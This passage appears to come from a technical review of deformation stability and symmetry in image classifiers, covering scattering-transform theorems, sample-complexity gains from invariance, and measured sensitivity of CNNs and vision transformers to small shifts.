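Here ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement, ‖Hτ‖ measures the second derivatives, and L is a logarithmic factor that stays bounded for pictures of limited size.

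The proof first compares the transform of the warped picture with a warped copy of the original picture's transform. These would be identical if every step commuted with warping. The modulus commutes exactly because it acts on each point separately. Convolution with a wavelet commutes only approximately, and Mallat bounds the error using the gradient and second derivatives of the warp. Each layer can add such an error, which explains the factor m. The proof then bounds the difference between the warped copy and the original transform, which is at most proportional to ‖τ‖/2^J because a map averaged over wide windows changes little over a short distance. A 2-pixel shift contributes 2/8 = 0.25 to the bracket with 8-pixel windows, but only about 0.03 with 64-pixel windows.

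If the window is at least ‖τ‖/‖∇τ‖ wide, the displacement term is no larger than the gradient, and the theorem gives the stability condition. For a stretch about the centre, this ratio is the distance from the centre to the edge, so the window must be at least about half as wide as the picture.

A representation that is zero for every picture would also satisfy the condition. Mallat rules out such useless solutions by proving that scattering, with all layers included, preserves the size of the signal, ‖S(x)‖ = ‖x‖. Stretching a picture by a fraction s increases ‖x‖, so it must also change the output by at least (s/2) ‖x‖. The upper bound for stretches is therefore of the right order, and only its constant could be improved.

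### Classification results from 2012

Bruna and Mallat tested scattering on MNIST digits without adding warped copies to the training set. The table gives error rates for a support vector machine using three representations, and for a convolutional network with learned filters. The Fourier magnitudes come from small windows. The best window width was 8 pixels, as it was for scattering.

| Training digits | Fourier magnitudes | Scattering, one round | Scattering, two rounds | Convolutional network |
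| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 7.4% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.8% | 0.62% | 0.43% | 0.53% |

The 0.43% error rate was a record for training without warped copies. With 300 training digits, a simpler classifier that fits a flat surface to each class's scattering vectors did even better, with 4.7% error. This classifier suits a stable representation because small warps move Φ(x) along roughly straight lines, which a flat surface can contain.

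On randomly rotated digits, scattering had an error of 4.4%, compared with 8.8% for an earlier convolutional network. This version of scattering is not invariant to rotation, so the classifier had to learn which differences to ignore from 12,000 rotated examples. Cohen and Welling's network later made about half as many errors as scattering on the same kind of test. On photographs of 61 materials taken from different angles and in different light, scattering had an error of 0.2%, compared with 1% for the Fourier spectrum.

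These tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show how often a warp changed a label. They also used digits and textures, where warps, rotations and lighting account for much of the variation within a class. Bruna and Mallat acknowledge that collections of everyday objects vary in ways that no such group of transformations captures, and that a network has to learn this variation from data. They suggest using scattering for the first two layers and training the rest.

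### Rougher warps

Mallat's theorem requires the warp to have two derivatives, which excludes warps with a crease. In *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, Nicola and Trapasso (2022) looked for the weakest condition that still guarantees stability. They proved stability for warps with one derivative, provided that the gradients at nearby points u and v differ by at most a constant times |u − v|^α for some α between 0 and 1.

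Nicola and Trapasso also construct a case in which stability fails even though the displacement is small. They squeeze a one-dimensional pattern and a warp of it to half their width, then to a quarter, and so on. Each squeeze halves the displacement but leaves its gradient and the strength of the pattern unchanged. They prove that the change in the scattering output never falls below a fixed positive amount, even as the displacement shrinks to zero.

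The theorem applies only to warps whose gradient is at most 1/2. This limits its use against attacks such as ADef, which owed much of its success to jitter along edges. If two neighbouring pixels move 0.3 pixels in opposite directions, the gradient between them is already 0.6.

The case in between is open. For example, the right half of a picture might stretch by 2% while the left half stays fixed, so that the displacement is continuous but its gradient jumps in the middle. For such warps, Nicola and Trapasso prove a bound that still grows as the picture's detail gets finer, though more slowly than any power of the fineness. Their proof relies on an estimate that has been proved only for one-dimensional signals.

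*On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the theory to different ways of measuring a signal's size. It proves stability under twice-differentiable warps for the norms L^q with 1 < q ≤ 2, including for versions that are invariant or equivariant to rotation. The paper leaves the case q = 1 open but suggests that stability probably fails there.

### General filters

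Trained networks do not use fixed wavelets. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, therefore allow almost any filters, including learned ones, and the usual nonlinearities and forms of pooling except max-pooling. They require only a normalisation that prevents the network from increasing distances between pictures. For pictures with no frequency above R, they prove

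‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C R ‖τ‖ ‖x‖.

A picture without fine detail changes little when its points move a short distance, so ‖x_τ − x‖ is at most C R ‖τ‖ ‖x‖. The network does not increase the distance between two inputs, so its output changes by no more than that.

The second part would hold for any function that does not increase distances, including one that returns the picture unchanged. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, object that the bound only shows that the representation is as sensitive to warps as the picture itself. The bound also depends on the displacement instead of its gradient, so it allows a large change under a plain shift. Wiatowski and Bölcskei themselves describe the bound as "effectively rendered void" for pictures with a large bandwidth, which include most photographs with sharp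 edges.

In a separate theorem in the same paper, the robustness does come from the architecture. If the layers shrink their maps by factors S₁, S₂ and so on, a shift by t pixels changes the features of layer n by at most a constant times |t|/(S₁S₂…Sₙ). Five layers that each halve their maps reduce an 8-pixel shift to a quarter of a pixel. But Wiatowski and Bölcskei model subsampling as a smooth shrinking of a continuous map, so their proof leaves out the values that real subsampling discards and the resulting aliasing, which makes real networks sensitive to one-pixel shifts.

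### When the network is trained

Bietti and Mairal came closer to ordinary networks. In each layer of their construction, a fixed nonlinear function turns the patch around every point into a long feature vector, possibly with infinitely many entries, without increasing distances. A Gaussian blur then averages neighbouring vectors. After n layers,

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖ + C₂ ‖τ‖/σ) ‖x‖,

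where σ is the width of the last blur. As in Mallat's theorem, the gradient has to be at most 1/2. The picture must also have been slightly blurred beforehand, as a camera sensor does.

The constant C₁ grows roughly with the cube of the patch width, which favours small patches. Patches 9 pixels wide reach a given final blur in half as many layers as patches 3 pixels wide, but C₁ is roughly 27 times as large, so the bound on the effect of the gradient is roughly 13 times weaker. In a test on MNIST with two layers, the representation changed almost in proportion to the strength of the warp, and larger patches tended to make it less stable.

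The construction can also include rotations. If the last layer averages over all orientations, the output is exactly invariant to a rotation of the whole picture and still satisfies the same bound for warps. A designer can therefore use group methods for rotations and this stability bound for warps, for which no suitable group exists.

| Theorem | Filters | Size of the warp | Effect of doubling the finest frequency |
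| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mallat | Fixed wavelets | Gradient, second derivatives, displacement relative to window | None |
| Wiatowski and Bölcskei | Almost any | Displacement | Bound doubles |
| Bietti and Mairal | Patches with Gaussian blur | Gradient, displacement relative to last blur | Bound grows by a fixed amount |

The link to trained networks is that many of them are linear functions of this one representation. Bietti and Mairal prove that for convolutional networks with Gaussian pooling and certain smooth activation functions, the score f(x) is the inner product of Φ(x) with a fixed vector. Training only chooses the vector. If ‖f‖ is its length, then

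|f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖.

Training determines the first factor, and the architecture determines the second. This argument requires a smoother activation than ReLU, but Bietti and Mairal prove a similar bound for ReLU networks that replaces ‖f‖ with the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify an input.

### From a bound to a label

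None of these theorems guarantees that a classifier keeps its label. Suppose "cat" scores 1 point higher than "dog", and the difference between the two scores is a linear function of Φ(x) with norm 20. The warp can't put "dog" ahead if it changes Φ(x) by less than 1/20 = 0.05. If the theorem only guarantees a change of at most 0.1, the label may still stay the same, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will. Dividing all the weights of the last layer by ten wouldn't help, because the lead would shrink by the same factor.

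The bound can also be too large to be informative. Scattering preserves size, so two of its outputs can hardly be further apart than 2 ‖x‖. Mallat proves that a constant exists for the gradient term but doesn't give its value. If it were 100, the bound for a 2% stretch would be 2 ‖x‖, which almost any pair of pictures would satisfy. In the ReLU version, 20 layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5, together multiply the bound by more than 3,000.

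Bietti and Mairal concede that such bounds may be too pessimistic, since they hold for every possible picture and a particular network may be much more stable. They also note that ordinary training does little to control the norm. Warp attacks can therefore succeed on trained networks without contradicting the theorems, and a given network's stability has to be measured. The scattering and kernel theorems describe convolutional layers and do not cover the self-attention of a vision transformer.

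### Stability and telling classes apart

A designer could strengthen the guarantees by averaging over wider windows or by keeping the norm small, but both make it harder to separate classes. Mallat proves that widening the scattering window never increases the distance between two pictures' representations, whether the pictures belong to different classes or are warped copies of each other. Bruna and Mallat chose the width by testing on held-out training images. The best window for digits was 8 pixels, about as far as strokes shift in handwriting. For textures, where position carries no information, the best window was the whole picture.

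The norm similarly limits how sharply a classifier can separate nearby representations. Suppose a slight warp turns a 1 into a picture that people read as a 7, and the two representations are 0.1 apart. A classifier that scores the 1 at +1 and the 7 at −1 must change its output by 2 over that distance, so its norm must be at least 20. That norm also weakens the guarantee for every other picture, including those whose label a small warp should not change.

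A large norm also weakens what theory can promise about new pictures. In the bound that Bietti and Mairal use, the gap between the error on training pictures and the error on new ones contains the term

‖f‖ / (γ √N),

multiplied by the typical size of the representation, where N is the number of training pictures and γ is the lead that the classifier must have on them. If separating similar-looking classes requires a norm ten times as large, keeping this term the same takes a hundred times as many training pictures.

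## What built-in symmetry saves in training data, in theory

Theorists have separately studied how many training pictures a designer saves by building in a symmetry that the task has. Most of this work concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number and its error is the squared difference from the true value, because this error can often be calculated exactly.

### The group average and the remainder

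Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any learned function f into two parts. The first is the group average f̄, which is the mean of f's outputs over all transformed copies of a picture and is therefore invariant. The second is the remainder f⊥ = f − f̄, which averages to zero over the transformed copies of any picture.

Suppose the group contains only the identity and the half turn, and the true value for a picture is 4 in both orientations. A model predicts 4 for the upright picture and 8 for the inverted one. Its group average is 6, and its remainder is −2 upright and +2 inverted. If both orientations are equally common, the model's mean squared error is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. The group average has a mean squared error of 4, and the difference of 4 is the mean square of the remainder.

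This holds in general. If f* is the true function and E is the mean over all pictures,

E(f − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*) f⊥] + E(f⊥)².

Within an orbit, f̄ − f* is constant and f⊥ has a mean of zero, so the middle term vanishes. The remainder f⊥ adds E[(f⊥)²] to the error and can never reduce it.

The proof needs f* to be invariant and all members of an orbit to be equally likely. If every picture in the example were upright, averaging would raise the original model's error from 0 to 4.

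The remainder is also the only part of f that a rotation from the group can change. But the theorem concerns only the remainder's mean square, so it doesn't guarantee worst-case accuracy.

### A regression example

Suppose a linear model predicts a number from an 8 × 8 picture by giving each of the 64 pixels a weight. If the true function is invariant to cyclic shifts to the left or right, all eight pixels in a row must have the same weight, which leaves 8 free parameters. The pixel values are independent and Gaussian, and the training labels contain noise with variance σ². Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, give the expected excess error of a least-squares fit, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise, as

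σ² p/(n − p − 1),

where p is the number of free parameters and n the number of samples.

| Fit with 200 samples | Expected excess error |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares, 64 weights | σ² · 64/135, about 0.47σ² |
| The same fit, averaged over the group afterwards | σ² · 8/135, about 0.06σ² |
| Invariant from the start, 8 weights | σ² · 8/191, about 0.04σ² |

Ordinary least squares would need about 1,600 samples to match the invariant fit, eight times as many.

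The saving depends on how many weights the symmetry removes, and the size of the group predicts this number poorly. Mirror reflection leaves 32 free weights and an excess error of 0.19σ², and quarter turns leave 16 weights and 0.09σ². The 64 cyclic shifts in both directions leave a single weight, and so do all the reorderings of the 64 pixels, although there are more than 10⁸⁹ of them.

The formula holds only when n is larger than p + 1, and the error grows without limit as n falls towards p. For the invariant fit, this happens near 8 samples. With that few samples, ordinary least squares picks the smallest weights that fit the data, and its error is still finite. Lawrence and colleagues point out that an invariant fit can therefore do worse than ordinary least squares even if the symmetry is true and the data are perfectly symmetric, at least without a penalty on large weights.

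### Kernel and random-feature models

A kernel method predicts the value for a new picture from its similarity to each training picture, measured by a fixed formula called the kernel. A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random, so training adjusts only the last layer. Theorists study both because very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under certain training conditions.

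For kernel regression, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove that the excess error is proportional to

(σ² V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true function, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. A finite group with |G| members divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by |G|. With quarter turns built in, 10,000 pictures are worth 40,000. A continuous group can also lower d, by one in the case of rotation through every angle. Up to a constant factor, no other method can improve on this rate for all functions of the given smoothness.

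Building in a symmetry can help as much as multiplying the training data by |G|, the number of transformations in the symmetry group, but that may lower the error very little. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) considers pictures with d pixel values and assumes only that the true function changes at a bounded rate. The error then falls with the number of samples n as n^(−2/(d+1)), with or without the symmetry. For d = 99 the exponent is 0.02, so four times as many samples lower the error by less than 3%. A 224 × 224 picture has 200,704 combinations of quarter turns and cyclic shifts, and even that many times the data would lower the error by only about 22% at the same exponent. The benefit also matches the full factor |G| only when the sample is large. If the true function is smoother, it is easier to learn and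 the same extra data help more.

Bietti and colleagues extend their result to sets of transformations that are not groups, which they use to model small deformations. The gain then depends on the size of the set, so the theory gives some reason to build in stability to warps as well.

In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) find that, for images with a very large number of pixels d, invariance reduces both the samples and the random features needed by a factor of d^α, where α depends on the group. For cyclic shifts, α is 1. A standard kernel therefore needs on the order of d³ samples to learn a cubic function, while an invariant one needs on the order of d². For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that is roughly 615,000 samples instead of 482 million, ignoring constants. Horizontal shifts alone have α = 1/2, which gives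 a factor of 28 on MNIST. Quarter turns have α = 0, because the group has only four elements and the reduction cannot grow with the number of pixels. Continuous shifts form an infinite group, but for a signal with d frequency components the reduction is still only a factor of d.

Mei and colleagues also tested kernels on MNIST digits cyclically shifted by random amounts. The invariant kernel reached the same error with far fewer samples. The saving grew as they kept more spatial frequencies in the pictures, then levelled off. They expected it to level off because the highest frequencies vary little between pictures.

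### Why augmentation need not give the same result

In kernel regression with a finite group, training a standard kernel on every transformed copy of every picture gives exactly the same predictions as an invariant kernel. Mei and colleagues cite this result to show that their savings also apply to augmentation. Averaging the outputs after training hardly helps in their setting, although it removed most of the excess error in the linear example. In that example, 200 samples were enough to estimate all 64 weights, and most of the error was noise in the remainder. In the setting of Mei and colleagues, the error comes from complicated parts of the true function that the model has not learned, and averaging can't recover them.

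For neural networks, the closest equivalent concerns ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that with full augmentation, an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant at every stage of training, even on pictures unlike the training data. For invariance, the argument is that the kernel gives a rotated picture and a training picture the same similarity as the original picture and the training picture rotated back. An augmented training set contains every rotated copy with the same label, so rotating the new picture only reorders the terms in the sum that gives the prediction.

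*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the theorem to networks of finite width with random augmentation, under conditions on the architecture and the starting weights. But the individual members of the ensemble are generally not equivariant, and training a single network produces just one such member. Gerken and Kessel expect its symmetry to be approximate and to hold mainly near the training data, towards the end of training. Augmentation also doesn't reduce the range of functions a single network can represent, so the space to search during training is no smaller.

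Augmentation must also cover the transformations that occur in use. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a small network on digits rotated by up to 72° in either direction, and its accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. Adding an operator that rotates the network's internal representation back to a standard pose kept accuracy nearly constant at all angles, but they have shown this only for simple digit pictures.

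### Classes seen in only some orientations

A training set may show some objects from every angle and others from only a few. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether a network can learn from the fully covered classes that rotation doesn't change an object's class, and apply this to the rest. They rotated MNIST digits to eight angles and removed the upright pictures of one class, such as the 5, from the training set. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing upright digits than on other new pictures. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

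One explanation comes from kernel theory. A kernel method labels the upright 5 by its similarity to the training pictures, which include tilted 5s and upright digits of other classes. The calculation doesn't use the fact that the other classes keep their labels when turned.

Perin and Deny turn this into a formula for two classes whose rotated pictures have a regular pattern of similarities, so that each row of the similarity table is the previous row shifted by one place. Fourier analysis splits such a table into frequencies with strengths λₖ. If the labels are +1 and −1 and one picture is missing, the prediction for it is its true label multiplied by 1 − r, with

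r = (1/λ_c) / (mean of all 1/λₖ),

where λ_c is the strength of the frequency that separates the classes. The prediction has the right sign only if r is below 1. Well-separated classes make λ_c large, which lowers r. Closely spaced angles make neighbouring pictures nearly identical, which makes other strengths small and the mean in the denominator large, so they lower r too.

Suppose there are two classes with two orientations each. If the similarity is 0.5 between pictures of the same class and 0.1 between classes, r is 0.57 and the method predicts 0.43 times the true label, which has the right sign. If the similarity is 0.2 within a class and 0.5 between classes, r is 2.51 and the prediction has the wrong sign.

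In the digit experiments, accuracy on the missing pose rose when Perin and Deny used more angles, as the theory predicts. The networks then succeed by interpolating between nearby angles, not by learning the symmetry as a general rule. An architecture with the right symmetry built in avoids the problem, and the theory also reproduces this result.

The formula assumes infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel, but a real network's kernel changes quickly early in training. This change does not always help. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that fully connected networks can be so poor at learning invariance to rotations and smooth deformations that a fixed kernel may work better. Convolutional networks learned invariance to deformations much better.

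### When the symmetry is false

Dinh and Deny left the digit 9 out of their experiments because a rotated 6 looks like a 9. If a 6 rotated by 180 degrees matches a 9 pixel for pixel, a classifier that is invariant to that rotation must give both the same label and get one of them wrong. More training data can't correct this, because no function the classifier can represent labels both correctly.

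A subtler problem arises when rotation leaves the label unchanged but some orientations are more common than others. Mugs in photographs usually stand upright, for example, so orientation can be a clue to what an object is. Lawrence and colleagues prove that if the labels and the loss respect the symmetry, an equivariant network trained by gradient descent ends up with the same weights however the individual training examples are rotated. The network therefore cannot learn from a class's typical orientation.

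A second classifier detects uneven orientations by learning to distinguish original examples from randomly transformed ones. If the data are symmetric, its accuracy can't exceed 50%. For quarter turns, the maximum on any data is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0° and leave the picture unchanged. The table shows results for MNIST under quarter turns and for ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional object shapes, under rotations in space.

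| | MNIST | ModelNet40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at detecting transformed examples | 86.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary network, original test set | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| Network trained with augmentation, original test set | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Equivariant network | 98.0% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary network, randomly rotated test set | 40.7% | 16.9% |

Augmentation and built-in symmetry both lowered accuracy on the original test sets, by a large margin on ModelNet40. But the ordinary network lost its advantage when the test examples were rotated out of their familiar orientations. Which network is better depends on whether unusual orientations will occur in use.

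Uneven orientations alone do not predict that augmentation will do harm. In QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the detector reached 98.3%, yet augmentation helped or did little damage for nearly all the chemical properties tested. Lawrence and colleagues therefore also measured how well orientation alone predicts the label. On ModelNet40, predicting from orientation gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On the QM9 properties they examined, it reduced the error by only a few percent.

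They suggest that symmetry may still help with aligned data because small parts occur at many angles even when whole objects do not. The detector was right 96.6% of the time when given all 1,024 points of a ModelNet40 shape, but only 55.6% of the time when given 10 neighbouring points. This is consistent with the argument for rotating filters inside a network, though no experiment has isolated the varied angles of small parts as the cause of any benefit.

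Their regression theory shows that the method of enforcing a symmetry matters too. With more samples than parameters and no penalty on large weights, full augmentation always lowers the expected error if the true function is invariant, however unevenly the data covers the orientations. Fitting a model without augmentation and then averaging its predictions over orientations can raise the error without limit. With more parameters than samples, augmentation can also raise the error, because it prevents the model from using a feature that changes under rotation, even when that feature closely tracks an invariant feature that determines the label.

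### What carries over to large pretrained networks

The theorems on data savings assume that the true function is exactly invariant, and most assume that all orientations are equally likely. Mei and colleagues also assume that images are spread evenly over a sphere or the corners of a cube, whereas photographs occupy a small and irregular part of the space of possible images. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's rates are for the hardest functions to learn at a given smoothness, and recognising everyday objects may be much easier.

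Large networks also learn their features, and much of that learning happens in pretraining, before the task in question. In the formulas, n is the number of training examples for a single task, starting from an untrained model. If a network has already learned to handle rotated edges and textures in pretraining, built-in symmetry saves fewer examples on the task. How many fewer depends on the pretraining data, which none of the theorems cover.

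Even if the fourfold saving in data is correct, a developer has to weigh it against the extra computation a group convolution requires, which might instead go toward a larger ordinary network or more training. Elesedy and Zaidi also leave open whether the best network for an invariant task must be equivariant in every layer.

Experiments only partly agree with the theory. Hölzl and colleagues found that the advantage of built-in quarter-turn symmetry shrank as training sets grew, as expected if symmetry saves data, but became a small disadvantage after pretraining. They also ran Lawrence and colleagues' detector on their nine image datasets, and its results did not predict where the symmetry helped.

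## How trained networks respond to small shifts and warps

The theorems do not establish how much invariance a network acquires in training, so researchers have measured it in trained models. Most apply a fixed or random change to each picture instead of searching for a harmful one. Their results are therefore closer to performance in ordinary use than the attack results are.

### One-pixel changes in convolutional networks

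Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, three from Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). They chose 1,000 photographs at random, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel, and counted how often the top label changed.

They made the pairs in four ways. The first cuts a random square out of the photograph, as in training, and moves the square diagonally by one pixel. The second shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, places it on a black canvas of 224 × 224 pixels and moves it by one pixel. The third does the same but fills the canvas with colours blended from nearby pixels. The fourth uses the black canvas but enlarges the shrunken photograph by one pixel instead of moving it.

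The highest rates of change approached 30%. With ordinary crops, the rate was only about 6% in the PyTorch networks.

| Share of top labels that changed | Random crop | Black canvas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The two versions of ResNet50 share a basic design, but one changed its label more than twice as often as the other with crops, so details of training or software evidently matter too. A label can also change because two labels were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss measured how much the top label's probability changed. In the PyTorch networks, it changed on average by about 4 percentage points for crops and 6 to 9 points on the black canvas, more than near-ties would explain.

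The networks change their labels more often with the black canvas mainly because their training images contained few objects that small. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph, the two more modern Keras networks changed their label about 30% of the time at 100 pixels, but only about 10% at sizes close to those typical in training.

A similar pattern appears with ordinary crops. Azulay and Weiss compared each test picture with the ten training pictures most similar to it. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. ImageNet photographs tend to be framed in similar ways. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the face. A network can therefore fit its training set while being invariant only for pictures of that kind. Unusual pictures are also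 harder to classify, which could explain part of the pattern, but similarity to the training set predicted sensitivity better than a network's confidence did.

New classifiers were trained on the outputs of intermediate layers to find where in the network the invariance disappears. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels predicted from early layers, and the rate rose with depth, as one would expect if each round of subsampling and nonlinearity adds some aliasing.

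Neither data augmentation nor blurred pooling made networks fully stable under small shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained three versions of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and shifted on a black canvas, and one on enlarged and cropped pictures. Augmentation improved stability mainly for pictures produced in the same way as the training pictures. In ImageNet networks with Zhang's blurred pooling, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predicted labels for small pictures on a canvas, and up to 20% for unusual crops.

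### Realistic shifts in large pretrained models

Some researchers expected that training on much more data would make networks robust without changing their architecture. Shifman and Weiss tested this in 2024 on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large image collection without labels, and OpenCLIP, which was trained to match about two billion images with their captions. They compared both with ordinary convolutional networks and the alias-free version of ConvNeXt.

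One experiment produced realistic shifts by resizing each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and moving a 224 × 224 crop within it. It used only photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop, so losing part of the object can't explain a change in the network's answer.

They measured two outputs, the class label and the nearest neighbour of the representation. The nearest neighbour is the picture, out of 1,300 in the same class, whose list of internal numbers is most similar. Many applications use these numbers directly, for example to search for similar images. In the table, "kept" means that the output did not change, whether or not the label was right.

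| Network | Accuracy | Label kept, random 1-pixel shift | Label kept, worst 1-pixel shift | Neighbour kept, worst 1-pixel shift | Label kept, worst shift at 9 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
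| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% |

Small shifts change a picture's label much less often than its nearest neighbour. With DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the label for fewer than 7% of the pictures but the nearest neighbour for nearly 38%. Keeping the same neighbour is a strict test, because two of the 1,300 candidates may be almost equally close, and a tiny movement of the representation is then enough to swap them. An image search would therefore often return a different picture after such a shift, even though the representation may have moved only slightly.

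Scale did not remove the sensitivity. OpenCLIP kept its label about as often as ResNet50, although the two may not be strictly comparable because Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a trained final layer. Removing aliasing had a larger effect. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the alias-free small ConvNeXt had about a quarter as many label changes and neighbour changes as the ordinary version. A larger ConvNeXt also did better than the ordinary small one, but it kept its labels only 94.4% of the time and its neighbours 65.6% of the time.

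Michaeli and Soudry found the same advantage for their alias-free transformer in 2025. They measured worst-case accuracy under shifted crops of up to six pixels, and under shifts of up to one pixel in steps of a sixth of a pixel. The alias-free network did best in both tests, although its guarantee covers neither kind of shift. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under shifted crops, but under the sub-pixel shifts it did better than three designs that mix in features of convolutional networks.

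Exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts also gives some protection against half-pixel shifts. Michaeli and Soudry's half-pixel attack includes 169 cyclic shifts, but a network with adaptive sampling makes the same prediction for any two that differ by whole pixels, so it can make at most four different predictions. The adaptive-sampling network's worst-case accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 71.3% for the standard XCiT-Small and 81.1% for the alias-free version.

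*Same Answer, Different Representations*, a study from February 2026, measures how vision-language models respond to shifted, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. It reports that their internal representations can likewise drift while the answer stays the same. Larger models were more accurate, but they often changed their answers at least as frequently as smaller ones.

### Measuring the response to an infinitesimal shift

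Results for one-pixel shifts depend on how the experimenter shifts the picture and fills the border. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid some of these choices by measuring how fast the output changes as a transformation begins. If T_t shifts or rotates a picture by an amount t, the Lie derivative of a classifier's scores f is

Lf(x) = limit of (f(T_t x) − f(x)) / t as t approaches 0.

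For example, if a shift of 0.01 pixels raises a score from 2.00 to 2.03, the derivative is about 3 per pixel. A feature map should move with the picture, so Gruver and colleagues first move it back by t to measure only the departure from equivariance. They then square the derivative, average it over the outputs and over many pictures, and call the result the local equivariance error, which is zero if the network is exactly equivariant.

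The derivative also shows how much each layer contributes. If a layer h feeds into a layer f, the chain rule gives

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J Lh(x),

where J describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. Suppose h has an error of 0.1, f multiplies it by 3, and f adds an error of 0.2 in the same direction. The total is then 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from h.

Gruver and colleagues traced most of the error in convolutional networks to subsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, cutting the image into patches contributed more than any other step, and the other nonlinear steps contributed fairly equally. Each layer of ResNet-50 contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause for all three.

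A single wave shows why aliasing has this effect. If a wave with 60 cycles across a picture is sampled at only 100 points, the samples look like a wave of 40 cycles running in the opposite direction. Moving the real wave right by a small distance b moves the apparent one left by 1.5b, so later layers receive a pattern that moves the wrong way. Gruver and colleagues prove that each wave's contribution to the error grows with the square of the gap between its true and apparent frequencies.

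They then measured 410 pretrained classifiers under small shifts, rotations and shears. More accurate models had smaller errors. Among models of similar accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention to combine patches. The transformers had evidently learned much of what the convolutional networks were supposed to have by design.

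Training and scale reduced the error more than blurred pooling did. ResNeXt-50, which is similar to ResNet-50, improved a great deal with a modern training recipe. Two important parts of that recipe, Mixup and CutMix, blend or paste together different training images and have no obvious connection with shifts. More parameters and more training data also helped. In a separate test on randomly rotated digits, a pretrained transformer reached an error of 1.14% after further training, half the 2.28% of Cohen and Welling's network, but the best rotation-equivariant network reached 0.68%.

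These results seem to conflict with the finding that plain transformers are more sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks. The size of the shift may explain part of the difference, since the transformer in Michaeli and Soudry's test did well on shifts of less than one pixel and badly on shifts of several pixels. It can't explain all of it, because Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels. They also compared models of equal accuracy across a large collection, while the other tests compared a few individual models.

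The error in learned equivariance was also larger on test pictures than on training pictures, and larger still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The increases were similar in convolutional networks and transformers, so the convolutional design gave no advantage here. The larger error on unfamiliar pictures agrees with Azulay and Weiss's result for atypical photographs.

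### How the pixel grid breaks rotation equivariance

A network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry can lose it when the stride does not fit the image size. Suppose a layer takes the largest value in each pair of neighbours, and a row has five values: 4, 1, 2, 3, 9. The pairs give 4 and 3, and the 9 is left over. After half a turn the row is 9, 3, 2, 1, 4, and the pairs give 9 and 2. An equivariant layer would give 3 and 4, the first output reversed.

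Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derive the condition that prevents this. For an image i pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and a stride of s, the number of pixels left over at the far edge is the remainder of (i − k) divided by s. A rotation moves these pixels to a different edge, while the layer still starts counting from the top left. Every layer therefore needs

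(i − k) mod s = 0.

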